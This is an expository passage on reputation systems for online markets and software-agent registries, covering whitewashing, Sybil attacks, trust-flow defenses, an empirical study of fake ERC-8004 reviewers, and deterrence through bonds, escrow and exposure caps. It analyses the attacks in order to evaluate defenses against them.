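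The discount probably lasts that long, because the cheaper profile in the experiment already had ten positive comments. A seller who cheats one buyer and then changes his name would then lose money. But a sewho cheats 20 buyers before changing his name is ahead until he has made more than 200 discounted sales, and by then buyers should be paying him most of the premium again.

How fast the discount on a new seller fades depends on how much buyers learn from each rating. The average seller in Cabral and Hortacsu's sample had 0.9% negative comments. A seller who gets 1% has a 90% chance of ten clean comments in a row, and a worse seller who gets 5% has a 60% chance, so ten clean comments are weak evidence of a good seller. A hundred clean comments are much stronger evidence, since the chances are then 37% and 0.6%. Buyers who reason this way should go on discounting a new seller for dozens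 of sales, which makes dues heavier than the three good acts suggested by the plain beta estimate.

Some early evidence casts doubt on whether a good record earns a premium. Friedman and Resnick cite two studies of eBay in which negative comments seemed to lower prices for some products, while positive comments had no clear effect. If that were generally true, a seller with no record would do almost as well as one with a long good record, and sellers would lose very little by taking a new name. However, these studies compared different sellers, and Cabral and Hortacsu suspect that such comparisons miss important differences between them. The postcard experiment avoids this problem because the same person sold the same goods under both names.

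Sellers don't always stay honest to protect a valuable name. One seller in Cabral and Hortacsu's data had 22,755 positive comments, but 11 of the last 25 comments before the account became inactive were negative. The decision rule would explain why sellers with worse records were more likely to leave, but we can't tell from the data how common whitewashing was, because a seller who came back under another name looks like a new seller.

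### Making newcomers pay, and what it costs them

The table compares four measures against whitewashing by what they demand of an honest newcomer.

| Measure | Cost to an honest newcomer | What she has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | The fee, which she may never earn back | Payment details, unless she can pay anonymously |
| Start at the lowest rating | More good acts before others trust her | Nothing |
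| Policy that adapts to recent strangers | Depends on how other strangers behaved | Nothing |
| Identity check | Time, and exclusion if she can't prove who she is | Her legal identity |

The fee has to exceed what one fraud brings in. Feldman and Chuang's evolutionary model shows why. A whitewasher who cheats in every round gets the payoff T from cheating and pays the price C of a new identity each time. An honest player gets a smaller payoff R in each round but pays C only once. If another round follows with probability w, the whitewasher does worse when

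C > (T − R)/w

With payoffs of 5 for cheating and 3 for cooperation, and w = 0.9, the fee must be above 2.2, slightly more than the extra profit from one fraud. A fee of that size is reasonable where every deal is small. Deterring a $5,000 fraud would take a fee of about $5,000, which few honest sellers would pay to join. The formula also assumes one fraud per identity. If late reports let a seller cheat several times before being caught, the fee would have to be higher still.

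Money also means less to some people than to others. In an example that Friedman and Resnick give, players stay for ten periods on average and can expect a total payoff of about 10. For the poor players, each unit of the fee costs one unit of payoff, and for the rich ones it costs a hundredth of a unit. To deter the rich from cheating once and paying again, the fee has to be at least 111. The poor would never pay that, so the fee shuts them out to keep the rich honest. Paying the fees back to the members would make them less of a burden, but people who expect to leave soon wouldn't recover their share, and others might stay only to collect. A long and tedious registration also works like a fee, except that nobody receives the time it takes. (A bond that the market returns to sellers who behave well is a different arrangement, because honest sellers get it back.)

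A low starting rating requires no money. According to Prost, the Sporas system starts newcomers at the lowest possible rating so that changing identity can't improve anyone's position. With a moving average at ρ = 0.01, this raises the number of good acts required of a newcomer from 92 to 161. The agent with 100 good and 100 bad acts would need only 134 to recover under its old name, so it would do better to keep that name.

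But buyers see a seller's history as well as the rating. An identity with a rating of zero and no history looks less threatening than one with a rating of zero and 100 complaints. If buyers prefer the blank record, a disgraced seller still gains by changing names. 161 good acts is also a lot to ask of an honest newcomer who only wants to sell a few things.

Prost's own design, which so far exists only as a specification and simulations, offers more than one way to enter the network. Those who vouch for a newcomer put up a stake, and the newcomer goes through a probation period. Vouching lets a newcomer borrow trust instead of building it from nothing, but it favours people who already know somebody in the network.

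Identity checks make whitewashing harder, because an agent registered under a legal name can't easily come back as someone else. But the checks may keep honest people away. Friedman and Resnick note that online support groups for illnesses such as AIDS couldn't function without some anonymity. They also describe a group of about 400 parents of premature babies that discovered an impostor, a supposed 15-year-old girl. Members agreed to give a coordinator information to prove they were parents, many stopped posting, and the suspicious atmosphere put off some newcomers.

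### One pseudonym that its owner can't replace

Preventing people from discarding their names stops whitewashing, and this doesn't require real names. Ford and Strauss (2008) blame most failures of accountability online on disposable identities, not on anonymity itself. Moore (2018) says a durable identity only has to stay the same over time within a particular setting.

Friedman and Resnick's remedy is to give each person one unreplaceable pseudonym for each "arena", such as a group of forums or a marketplace. An intermediary issues the pseudonyms without learning who uses which. It does this with a blind signature, a cryptographic method that they explain with an envelope and carbon paper:

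- A player writes her chosen pseudonym on a sheet, puts it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
- The intermediary checks her signature and makes sure that she hasn't asked for a pseudonym in this arena before. It then signs the closed envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet inside.
- The player opens the envelope and shows the signed sheet to the others as proof that this is her only such pseudonym.

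In the electronic version, the pseudonym is a cryptographic key, and the player multiplies it by a random number so that the intermediary knows she has a pseudonym but not which one. The intermediary could still guess by matching each new pseudonym in the arena with the latest request, so a careful player waits a random time before using hers.

People can still use ordinary throwaway names, but others then have no reason to trust them. In equilibrium, everyone uses permanent names, newcomers don't have to accept poor treatment before they are trusted, and players punish only those who have just cheated or made a mistake. Unlike an entry fee, the scheme also works when some members are richer than others.

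The operator still has to choose how wide an arena should be. A single pseudonym for all online auctions would make a bad record follow a seller everywhere and give buyers more evidence about him. It would also let people connect activities he has good reason to keep apart, such as selling sex toys and children's toys, which is Friedman and Resnick's example.

A permanent name also makes the treatment of old offences more important. Honest agents can use whitewashing too, to escape a record ruined by a run of accidents that the system never discounts. If they can no longer change names, the rating rule has to let them recover. Friedman and Resnick's players face only one period of punishment, whereas the plain beta estimate would require four good acts for every failure, however old.

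The intermediary also has to be sure that each real identity belongs to a different person. Someone who borrows friends' identities could collect several permanent pseudonyms in one arena. Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs.

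## Sybil attacks: many identities under one owner

A trader who borrows three friends' identities holds four names at once. Where names cost nothing, a program can hold thousands. In a Sybil attack, one owner runs many identities side by side, so that, unlike a whitewasher's successive names, they can vouch for each other. (The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities.)

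### What the extra identities do

Most obviously, a seller can use fake customer accounts to report good deals that never took place. The same accounts can slander a rival.

An attacker can also use extra identities to shift blame away from the main one. In a wireless network, an attacker might control two consecutive nodes on a route, using the first to forward every packet and the second to drop them. The neighbours then lower the second node's rating but not the first's. A seller could do the same with a courier service that he secretly owns. The tracking record would show that the parcel disappeared after he handed it over, which would normally be good evidence of his innocence.

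Finally, an attacker can spread its betrayals over many identities so that no single identity looks bad. A change detector that allows one agent about 11 extra failures before the alarm allows 100 agents about 1,100, if the agents together do enough trade.

Ratings have a similar weakness, but only if newcomers start high. Under a moving average, the cancellation that limited a single agent's bad acts also works for an identity that starts at a rating of r₀ and must stay at θ or higher:

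bad acts ≤ (1 − θ)n + (r₀ − θ)/ρ

The first term depends on the number of acts n, so dividing the same trade among more identities doesn't change it. The second term is a bonus for each new identity. With a threshold of 0.8 and newcomers rated 0.9, 100 identities allow up to 1,000 extra bad acts at ρ = 0.01 and up to 100 at ρ = 0.1. If newcomers start at or below the threshold, there is no bonus at any update speed.

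### How many fake reports it takes

The update speed determines how many reports an attacker needs to move a rating, and a limit on reports per identity determines how many identities the attacker needs to send them. The table shows what it takes to raise a newcomer's rating from 0.5 to a threshold of 0.8 under a moving average, if the system accepts every report as true.

| | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 |
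|---|---|---|
| False reports needed | 9 | 92 |
| Identities needed, ten reports each | 1 | 10 |
| Identities needed, one report each | 9 | 92 |
| Cost at $5 per identity, one report each | $45 | $460 |
| Cost if identities and reports are free | $0 | $0 |

Slow updating and a strict limit multiply the money or effort needed to create an identity, so they help when that amount is substantial and are useless when it is zero. The same is true of rules that give new accounts little weight, such as the starting allowance in Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, which has to shrink as the number of accounts grows.

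Update speed matters even less to an attacker who keeps reporting. Suppose a bad seller's real customers give him 0.3 on average. If his fake customers file 2.5 perfect reports for every honest one, his average settles at (0.3 + 2.5)/3.5, or 0.8. A rating that updates more slowly takes longer to reach 0.8 but still gets there. If the system uses the median instead of the average, the attacker needs to file about half of all reports, which is easy for someone who can create fake customers at will.

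### Why strangers can't prove that they are separate

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows why a network can't simply count its members. In its model, participants know each other only from messages. Conditions are otherwise favourable, since every message arrives and nobody can block anyone else's. An identity might be a cryptographic key, which can prove that two messages came from the same party but not that two keys belong to different parties.

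Without a trusted authority, a participant can only test whether identities are separate by setting them a task that one party couldn't do alone. Douceur considers tasks that use three scarce resources: communication, storage and computation. A participant can demand replies within a short time, ask each identity to store a large block of unique data, or set a puzzle, such as finding an input that makes a scrambling function produce a number ending in n zero bits. Solving the puzzle takes a number of attempts proportional to 2ⁿ⁻¹, while checking the answer takes one.

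He then proves four limits on what such tests can achieve:

- An attacker with the resources of 50 minimal participants can pass for 50 of them. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so anyone with a data centre gets many identities.
- If the tests take place at different times, one machine can pass any number of them in succession. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the data, but then honest members have to fill most of their disks with it.
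- If members accept anyone whom q existing identities vouch for, a group of q attackers can vouch for as many fakes as it likes. A smaller group can do so too if it has enough resources to pass for q members.
- If honest members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can present a different identity to each group of q members. With 10,000 honest members and q = 10, that makes 1,000 identities.

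Tests therefore work only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone else at the same moment, and each identity must be vouched for by more others than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system.

The alternative is an authority that gives each party one identity. Some systems depend on one implicitly. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that derived a node's identity from its internet address, and so relied on the organisation that allocates addresses. A change in how computers choose their addresses could undo the protection. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that the authority's identities are unique. In practice, somebody has to check them by hand or in person, and find and cancel the lost and stolen ones.

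This result is less damaging to rating systems than to storage networks. A storage network that keeps three copies of a file needs three separate machines, but a rating system can tolerate fake identities as long as they don't gain their owner any influence. The next question is whether some formula could ensure that.

### A public score that attackers can copy

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, prove that no symmetric reputation function is safe from Sybils. Traupman, drawing on this result, explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the members leaves their ratings unchanged. The ratings then depend only on the pattern of reports, and no member's opinion has special status. Most public scores are symmetric.

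The reason is easy to see. Suppose the best seller in a market of 1,000 members has a rating of 0.95 and the attacker has 0.4. The attacker creates a fake counterpart for every member and has the fakes file exact copies of all the reports in the market. The real and the fake market now have the same pattern, so a symmetric function has to give the fake best seller the same rating as the real one. The attacker owns an identity that ties for first place. (A function that gives everybody the same rating escapes the argument, but it is no use to anyone.)

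The theorem shows only that the attack is possible, and the copy needs as many identities as the market has members. The theorem also treats the network as static. A market that records when each report arrived could at first tell the copy from the original, because the copied reports would all be new. A patient attacker could get past this check by building the fake market at the pace of a real one, so the check makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it permanently.

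### Trust measured from where one stands

Cheng and Friedman also show that some asymmetric functions resist Sybils. These measure trust from a chosen starting node, so the same seller can have different ratings for different users. A fake market with no links to the starting node gets no trust, however closely it resembles the real one.

Maximum flow, the standard example, treats trust like water in pipes, where each pipe's capacity is the amount one person trusts another with. A seller's rating is the largest flow that can reach the seller from the person asking for the rating.

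Suppose Dana is choosing between two sellers she doesn't know. She would trust Ann with $5 and Ben with $4. Ann trusts the honest seller with $4 and the attacker with $2, while Ben trusts the honest seller with $2 and the attacker with $1. For each seller, these amounts are within what Dana would trust Ann and Ben with, so they count in full. The honest seller gets a rating of 4 + 2 = 6 and the attacker gets 2 + 1 = 3.

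The attacker now creates 1,000 fake identities, and each of them declares that it trusts the attacker with $10.

| Rating | Honest seller | Attacker alone | Attacker with 1,000 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all declared trust | 6 | 3 | 10,003 |
| Maximum flow from Dana | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The fake accounts add high-capacity links within the attacker's group, but all flow from Dana still has to enter the group through Ann's $2 link or Ben's $1 link. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the flow can't exceed the total capacity of any set of links that separates the source from the destination. Those two links form such a set, so the limit is $3. The attacker can raise its total only by persuading honest people to trust it more or by taking over an honest account. If it took over Ann's account, it could use all of Dana's $5 link to her, raising its total to $6.

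The cap of 3 applies to the group as a whole. If Dana looks up the fakes one at a time, each can have a rating of 3, because the attacker can pass all its incoming trust to any one of them. She could then lend $3 to each of 1,000 identities. To prevent this, she has to subtract every open deal from the links that supported it, so that the attacker's identities share $3 between them.

This problem appears in systems where participants do work for one another and keep accounts of who owes whom. Seuken and Parkes stated in an early result that no system meeting three particular requirements could prevent what they called strongly beneficial Sybil attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* finds that this result fails under a stricter definition of benefit, and proposes a minimal set of requirements for resistance. Whether transitive trust (trusting a friend's friend) is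 compatible with Sybil resistance thus depends on how one measures the attacker's gain.

Maximum flow also protects a seller's rating better than its rank. If Dana knows of a rival only through the attacker's recommendation, the attacker can withdraw that recommendation and rank above the rival without gaining any trust itself.

### Pre-trusted peers

A public score can also become asymmetric if the designer picks the starting nodes for everyone. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, uses a few pre-trusted peers as its starting nodes. Each peer divides its trust among the peers that have served it well. The algorithm repeatedly passes trust along in those proportions until the amounts settle. A peer's rating is its final share of all the trust in the network.

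Without pre-trusted peers, a group of Sybils that trust only each other would keep whatever came in and eventually hold all the trust. EigenTrust therefore returns a fraction a of all trust to the pre-trusted peers at every step. If honest peers give a share s of their trust to the attacker's group, and the group gives nothing back, its total T settles where

T = (1 − a)[T + s(1 − T)]

With a = 0.1 and s = 1%, the group ends up with 8.3% of all trust. The formula doesn't depend on the number of fakes, so two identities collect as much trust in total as 2,000.

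But two identities gain much more trust than one. A single attacking identity can't trust itself, so it has to pass its trust on to honest peers, and its share settles at only 0.9%. With a second identity to pass trust back and forth, the attacker's total is nine times higher. EigenTrust limits the attack, but attackers still have a reason to add the second identity. Raising a to 0.5 reduces the gain to a factor of two, but then half of all trust returns at every step to the peers the designer chose to trust in advance, and other members' experience counts for less.

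The scheme also depends on choosing the pre-trusted peers well. These are usually founders and early members, who act as a small central authority. An attacker who takes control of one gains a permanent supply of trust.

### Friendship as a scarce resource

SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), by Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, defend against Sybil attacks without favouring particular accounts. They rely on friendships with honest people, which an attacker can't mass-produce. An attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to each other, but each link to an honest person, known as an attack edge, requires deceiving that person.

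In both systems, a member who wants to check a stranger compares random walks through the friendship network. Each walk goes from friend to friend for a set number of steps. Walks that start from two honest members are likely to meet, because both wander over the whole honest part of the network. A walk that starts among the Sybils rarely gets out, because few attack edges lead out.

The guarantee limits the number of fakes accepted per attack edge. In a network of n honest members, this limit grows roughly with √n log n for SybilGuard and with log n for SybilLimit. With a million members, it is around 2,000 fakes per edge for SybilGuard and between 10 and 30 for SybilLimit.

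A storage network with a million members could easily tolerate 30 fake accounts per attack edge, but that many would distort a seller's rating. With ten attack edges, an attacker would have at least 100 accepted accounts, enough to raise a newcomer's rating from 0.5 to 0.8 even if ρ = 0.01 and each account files one report. A rating system would need both the bound on fake accounts per edge and a limit on how much influence can pass through each edge, as in maximum flow.

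The guarantees also depend on the honest part of the network being well connected, so that a short walk can reach any part of it. Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) compared several of these defences and found that they all essentially rank accounts by how closely they connect to the trusted starting node, which in effect picks out the community around it. When the honest network consists of separate communities, the defences cannot reliably distinguish distant honest people from Sybils, because a village with three links to the outside world looks much like an attacker with three attack edges.

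Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013) reached a similar conclusion in a review of the field. They argued against trying to separate all the honest accounts from all the fake ones, because real social networks are often loose collections of communities. A user can more realistically get a ranked list of trustworthy accounts from her own part of the network. Accounts in other communities are then left unrated rather than classed as fake.

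Attack edges are not always scarce. Many people accept friend requests from strangers, and fake accounts on real networks have befriended many honest users. Links are harder for an attacker to get if they record money or labour rather than a click.

### Fake reviewers in a registry of software agents

Until recently, researchers mostly tested these ideas on simulated attackers. In 2026, software agents that buy and sell services began to register on public blockchains, which gave researchers a large natural experiment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) calls such settings open environments because agents meet there through public infrastructure with no central governing authority.

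In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard that gives each agent an identity and a public record of feedback. They collected every registration and feedback report on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May, covering 173,473 agents and about 155,000 reports. Anyone with a wallet (a blockchain account) can rate an agent, except from the address that owns or operates it. An owner can get around this restriction by sending a little money to a new wallet and rating the agent from there.

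The standard deliberately leaves scoring and protection against Sybils to others, and its specification warns against averaging reports from everybody. But the basic summary function returns a plain mean, and a report can contain almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 reports averaging 99.9, so a single report of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. A mean over that many reports updates very slowly, because each new report has a weight of less than 0.07%, but this doesn't protect the average when the value of a report is almost unlimited.

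Restricting reports to a range from 0 to 100 makes the attacker file more of them. To lift an agent with n ratings from an average of m to a threshold τ takes

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with 20 ratings and an average of 70 needs 40 of them to reach 90. At the median fee of $0.0027 per report on Base, one of the three chains, that costs 11 cents. Most agents had so few ratings that a single perfect one was enough. The typical Base agent whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received $0.70, which is 259 times the price of the report.

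A limit on reports per wallet would add little to the cost of submitting many reports. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times, which cost about $3 in total at the median fee. Under a limit of one report per wallet, the reviewer would have needed 1,181 wallets and paid the same reporting fees, plus a small amount to set up each wallet.

### Who counts as a Sybil

Nobody can see who owns a wallet, so Xiong and colleagues used its first funder as a proxy for its owner. A new wallet needs money before it can pay fees, and they traced where each reviewer's first money came from. If two reviewers' wallets led back to the same first funder, they flagged both as Sybils.

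| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in the other affected scores | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

On Ethereum, the flagged reviewers concentrated on agents that appeared ready to offer services. Of the 253 rated agents with a valid registration file and at least one declared service, 205 (81%) had flagged feedback, and 61 of those had no other feedback. When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged feedback from the other 144, their scores fell by a median of 15.9 points. They conclude that attackers were inflating the scores of the agents that customers were most likely to choose.

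It seems plausible that wallets with the same funder have the same owner, but labelling them on that basis can be wrong in both directions. An exchange may pay out to thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet, and a company may fund wallets for its users. An attacker can also avoid the label by funding each wallet from a different source.

The behaviour of some groups makes the suspicion stronger. In one case on Base, a single operator funded 80 wallets through the same contract. Each of them gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions. Fifty-six wallets followed exactly the same routine, with eight transactions, then ten reports in a row, then silence. It is hard to think of 80 satisfied customers who would behave like this. (These wallets apparently fall outside the headline figures, because the label ignores first payments that came from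 contracts.)

The changes in score are harder to interpret than the flags. ERC-8004 has no common scale, and reviewers use the same field for marks out of 100, marks out of five and yes-or-no answers. If the flagged reviewers gave an agent 100 out of 100 and an honest one recorded a 1 for "reachable", removing the flagged reports would lower the agent's score sharply for reasons that had little to do with quality. The remaining reports aren't necessarily honest either. Removing flagged feedback raised scores on BNB Smart Chain, though the flagged reviewers weren't necessarily slandering agents. One group of 20 reviewers filed 21,863 reports there, and 73% of them gave a score of 70, which lowers the average of any agent that others rate more highly.

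Xiong and colleagues recommend medians, fixed scales, limits per reviewer and per funder, and proof that the reviewer has paid the agent. A reviewer's own claim of payment would not be sufficient proof. On Base, about 92.6% of the reports that claimed a payment came from flagged reviewers, nearly the same share as among reports with no evidence of any dealings. Even a genuine payment proves little by itself, because an attacker can pay its own agent from its own wallet and lose only the transaction fee.

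### Making fakes pay strangers

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, try to solve the problem of self-payment with maximum flow, using payments as the links. Trust flows from the buyer who wants a recommendation to a provider she has paid, then to another buyer who paid the same provider, and then to a provider that the second buyer has paid but the first doesn't know. The size of each payment limits the flow.

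A fake buyer can enter this network only by paying a provider that she already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. If the attacker spends m dollars this way, its score can't exceed m, whether it splits the money across two fakes or 2,000. The proof is the same as in Dana's case, because all the attacker's trust has to cross the links formed by the payments to honest providers.

Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, from a system that agents use to buy online services. They tested provider ratings on 813 buyers who later paid a provider that was new to them. A good rating should rank that provider first for the buyer, and a secure rating should also make it expensive for an attacker to take that top spot.

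| Rule | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

For a given buyer, collaborative filtering scores a new provider by how many other buyers have paid both it and a provider the buyer already uses, so an attacker needs only a tiny payment from each fake identity. Plain maximum flow is much more expensive to manipulate but predicts badly, because it caps every provider's score at the buyer's own past spending. Many providers reach that cap, and 78% of buyers had providers with tied scores. Amplified flow raises the cap when several buyers support the same provider. It predicts about as well as collaborative filtering and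 costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the preceding 90 days.

The 20% figure is for ranking first with every buyer at once, and smaller attacks are cheaper. Ranking first with the biggest buyer, who had spent $12,612, cost $291, or 2.3% of that spending. The attacker also receives real services from the honest providers it pays, so it loses less than the full amount if it can use or resell those services.

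The more serious weakness is an assumption that the attacker doesn't own any provider the buyer already pays. The typical payment is one cent, so it can't be very hard to get a buyer to try a cheap, useful service. Suppose the attacker owns such a service and the buyer has spent $1 there. The attacker creates 100 fake buyers, and each pays $1 to that service and $1 to the provider it wants to promote. The attacker keeps all the money except the fees, which come to $3.40 for 200 payments at Ramji and colleagues' average of $0.017. By their formulas, the promoted provider gets a score of about 100 under amplified flow and about 1 under plain maximum flow. Amplified flow is more accurate because it relaxes the cap on the buyer's own links, but only that cap would have contained this attack.

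Payments are also an imperfect sign of satisfaction. If a customer pays for a service and gets nothing, the system still counts the payment in the provider's favour. Repeat purchases would be better evidence, but 51% of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment. A payment-based rating also needs complaints or refunds as evidence, which brings back the problem of false reports.

New buyers get no recommendations until they have paid somebody, and a new provider gets no score until some connected buyer tries it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved providers, so a small authority returns here too. (The study comes from the research arm of Circle, the company that issues the digital currency used in most of these payments, and nobody else appears to have repeated the test yet.)

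### One person, many agents

Proof of personhood counters Sybil attacks by giving each person exactly one credential. The issuer might scan people's irises or have them meet in person at a fixed time. Like Friedman and Resnick's single pseudonyms, the credential can hide its owner's name. In Douceur's terms, the issuer is a trusted authority, except where people verify each other at the same moment. That comes close to meeting his requirement that identities be tested simultaneously.

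Such a credential shows that a rater is a distinct person, not whether a seller is any good. People can also sell or lend their credentials. If using one costs $5, a rating provides only about $460 of protection even with slow updates, as the earlier table shows.

One agent per person would be the wrong rule in any case, because large numbers of identities with one origin can be legitimate. A shop may run one agent to answer customers and another to order stock, and it makes sense to rate them separately because they do different jobs. In Xiong and colleagues' data, the service network Olas held 605 agent identities that corresponded to different services. Another platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

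The harm comes from the agents' votes rather than their number. A market can let a person run as many agents as she likes and still count all their reports about a given seller as one. It can also make them share a single allowance for risky deals, so that dividing a fraud among 100 agents gains nothing. Xiong and colleagues similarly recommend limiting influence per principal (the person or company behind an agent) instead of per address. This requires identifying which agents share a principal, but not who the principal is.

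## Limiting what a good rating allows

If one person's agents share an allowance, it has to be in place before they cheat. No update rule can undo the first betrayal, because the rating changes only after it happens. But a market can make that betrayal unprofitable or keep the sum at risk small.

### When betrayal doesn't pay

Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, derives a deterrence condition for networks that pay people to run hardware such as wireless hotspots. In slightly simplified form, betrayal doesn't pay if

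gain ≤ d × (B + V)

The gain is how much more the agent makes by cheating than it would have made honestly. B is a bond, money that the agent deposits in advance and forfeits if the market punishes it. V is the present value of the future business it loses along with its rating. The detection gap d is the probability that the market punishes a cheat, minus the probability that it punishes an honest agent by mistake. B and V are both multiplied by d because an undetected cheat keeps its rating as well as its bond. If cheating doesn't make punishment more likely, d is zero and no bond is large enough to deter it.

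Suppose a seller can gain $800 by not shipping an item. The market punishes 81% of such frauds and 1% of honest sales, so d is 0.8 and the penalty must be worth at least $1,000. If the market punishes only 41% of frauds, d is 0.4 and the penalty must be worth $2,000.

| What the seller plans to do after the fraud | Bond needed, d = 0.8 | Bond needed, d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep his name and lose $600 of future profit | $400 | $1,400 |
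| Return under a new name and lose $100 | $900 | $1,900 |
| Leave for good | $1,000 | $2,000 |

For a seller who plans to leave, V is zero and only the bond deters him. The market can't tell who is about to leave, so it has to require the larger bond from everyone. At d = 0.8, an honest seller then loses an average of $10 per sale in bonds forfeited by mistake, compared with $4 if the bond were $400.

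Deterrence through ratings also costs money, because the threat of losing a rating deters an agent only if the rating brings in extra income. In Qazi's numerical example, working costs a provider 10 units per period, and it could earn 2 units elsewhere. Honest providers fail 5% of audits, posting a bond costs them 10% of its value per period, and the penalty has to be worth 20 units. By Qazi's formulas, a network that relied on ratings alone would have to pay honest providers an average of 32 units per period. With a bond of 10 units it would pay 23.5, and with a bond of 20 it would pay 15. Bonds therefore save the network money, but they shut out providers who can't afford them.

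### Who can afford a bond

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose bond is a fixed share of the business it handles. Suppose the agent could steal everything that customers entrust to it, earns a 10% fee for honest work, and loses 2% of the bond's value by tying the money up. If it cares only about the present deal, their formula requires a bond of about 92% of the sum entrusted. This figure ignores the cost of doing the work and assumes that a cheat always forfeits the bond. An agent with $1,000 could therefore handle only about $1,090 of other people's money at once.

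A bond has to be larger when misconduct may go undetected. In *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of government for economies of software agents, an agent has to lock up about $376,000 for a job worth $100,000. At 5% annual interest, that costs only about $52 for a 24-hour job, but an agent that doesn't have the $376,000 can't post the bond. Agents could pool their deposits, which *AgentCity* leaves for future work, but the members would then have to judge one another's honesty.

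The bond also has to match the total value of all the deals open at the same time. A $1,000 bond does little to deter a seller who can take $100 from each of 140 buyers before the first complaint arrives. The seller mustn't be able to withdraw the bond before those complaints arrive, so Qazi's design keeps it locked for a period after he asks for it back.

Someone also has to decide when an agent forfeits its bond. In Qazi's model, auditors report on the agent's work and a program carries out the punishment automatically. This guarantees that the punishment happens, but the auditors can still be wrong. If the bond goes to the buyer who was harmed, buyers have a reason to invent complaints.

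As a partial remedy, Mittal suggests that independent evaluators who certify agents post a bond. A harmed customer can collect it only if someone repeats the evaluation and finds that the evaluator inflated the result. This works only for tasks whose answers can be checked, and Mittal acknowledges that an evaluator can still bias a repeatable test by choosing favourable tasks.

### Holding the payment back

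In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has delivered. A seller who doesn't ship the goods gets no money, whatever his rating and whether or not he plans to leave. Gatta and colleagues describe a standard for software agents, ERC-8183, in which the customer pays into escrow, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money or refund it.

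*AME* (2026), a proposal for crediting contributors in markets for generative AI, includes the withheld payment in its deterrence condition, along with the bond and the lost reputation. It concludes that agents need little or no bond once the lost reputation is worth at least as much as cheating saves, but by its own formula this also depends on how often cheating is detected. Suppose a job pays $200, cheating saves $100 of work, and the lost reputation is worth $100. If the evaluator catches one cheat in five, an agent that cheats with no bond can expect to lose 20% of $300, or $60, which is less than the $100 it saves.

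Escrow moves the power to cheat from the seller to other people. A buyer can falsely reject good work, an evaluator can take bribes, and whoever holds the money can steal it, as Evolution's administrators did.

Evaluating a job can also cost far more than the job itself. Ramji and colleagues point out that evaluators may charge a minimum of $1, while the typical payment between software agents is one cent. Random checks would be cheaper. If an inspector checks one job in 1,000 at $1 each, the average cost is a tenth of a cent per job. An agent that can gain at most one cent per job would then need a bond of $10. This assumes that the inspector recognises every cheat and that the agent can't tell which jobs the inspector will check.

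Delayed payment ties up a seller's working capital. A seller who makes ten $100 sales a day, spends $75 on each item, and gets paid after 14 days has $10,500 of his own money tied up at any time. A newcomer with $1,000 could make only about one such sale a day. The delay protects buyers only if they can discover and report a fraud before the seller is paid, so shortening it to help sellers with little capital weakens the protection.

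### Caps tied to the record

An exposure cap uses an agent's record to limit how much others may entrust to it, so the agent needs no deposit. If a deal may be worth at most 10% of an agent's past honest trade, an agent with $1,000 of honest trade can steal at most $100 in one deal. To steal $5,000 in one deal, it must first do $50,000 of honest trade.

A better rating brings an agent more future business, which is a reason to stay honest, but it also attracts larger deals, which give the agent more to steal. Gatta and colleagues show that the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if the sum an agent can steal grows fast enough compared with the profit it expects from staying honest. Capping what a good rating allows slows the growth of the sum an agent can steal.

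If the cap applies to the total value of all open deals, an identity can never steal more than a tenth of its honest trade. The same limit applies to any number of identities combined, so theft makes up at most one eleventh of an attacker's total trade. This holds even for a seller who is about to leave. It requires the market to count only genuine trade, to count a deal only after the complaint period ends, and to give newcomers no starting allowance.

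But a cap limits the theft without necessarily making it unprofitable. If the attacker earns nothing on honest deals, he gets only $100 for completing $1,000 of them. If he earns a 25% margin, he makes $250 while he builds the record and then steals another $100. The record costs him nothing, so he still has an incentive to steal before he leaves. Lowering the cap to 5% would halve what he takes but slow every honest seller's growth.

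The cap slows down honest newcomers. Because it is 10% of past trade, they couldn't sell anything without a starting allowance. If the market credits each newcomer with $100 of past trade, a seller who always trades at the limit needs 66 sales before he can sell one item for $5,000. Someone who wants to sell a single used car would have to use escrow instead. The credit also lets each new identity steal $10, so an attacker with 1,000 identities could take $10,000.

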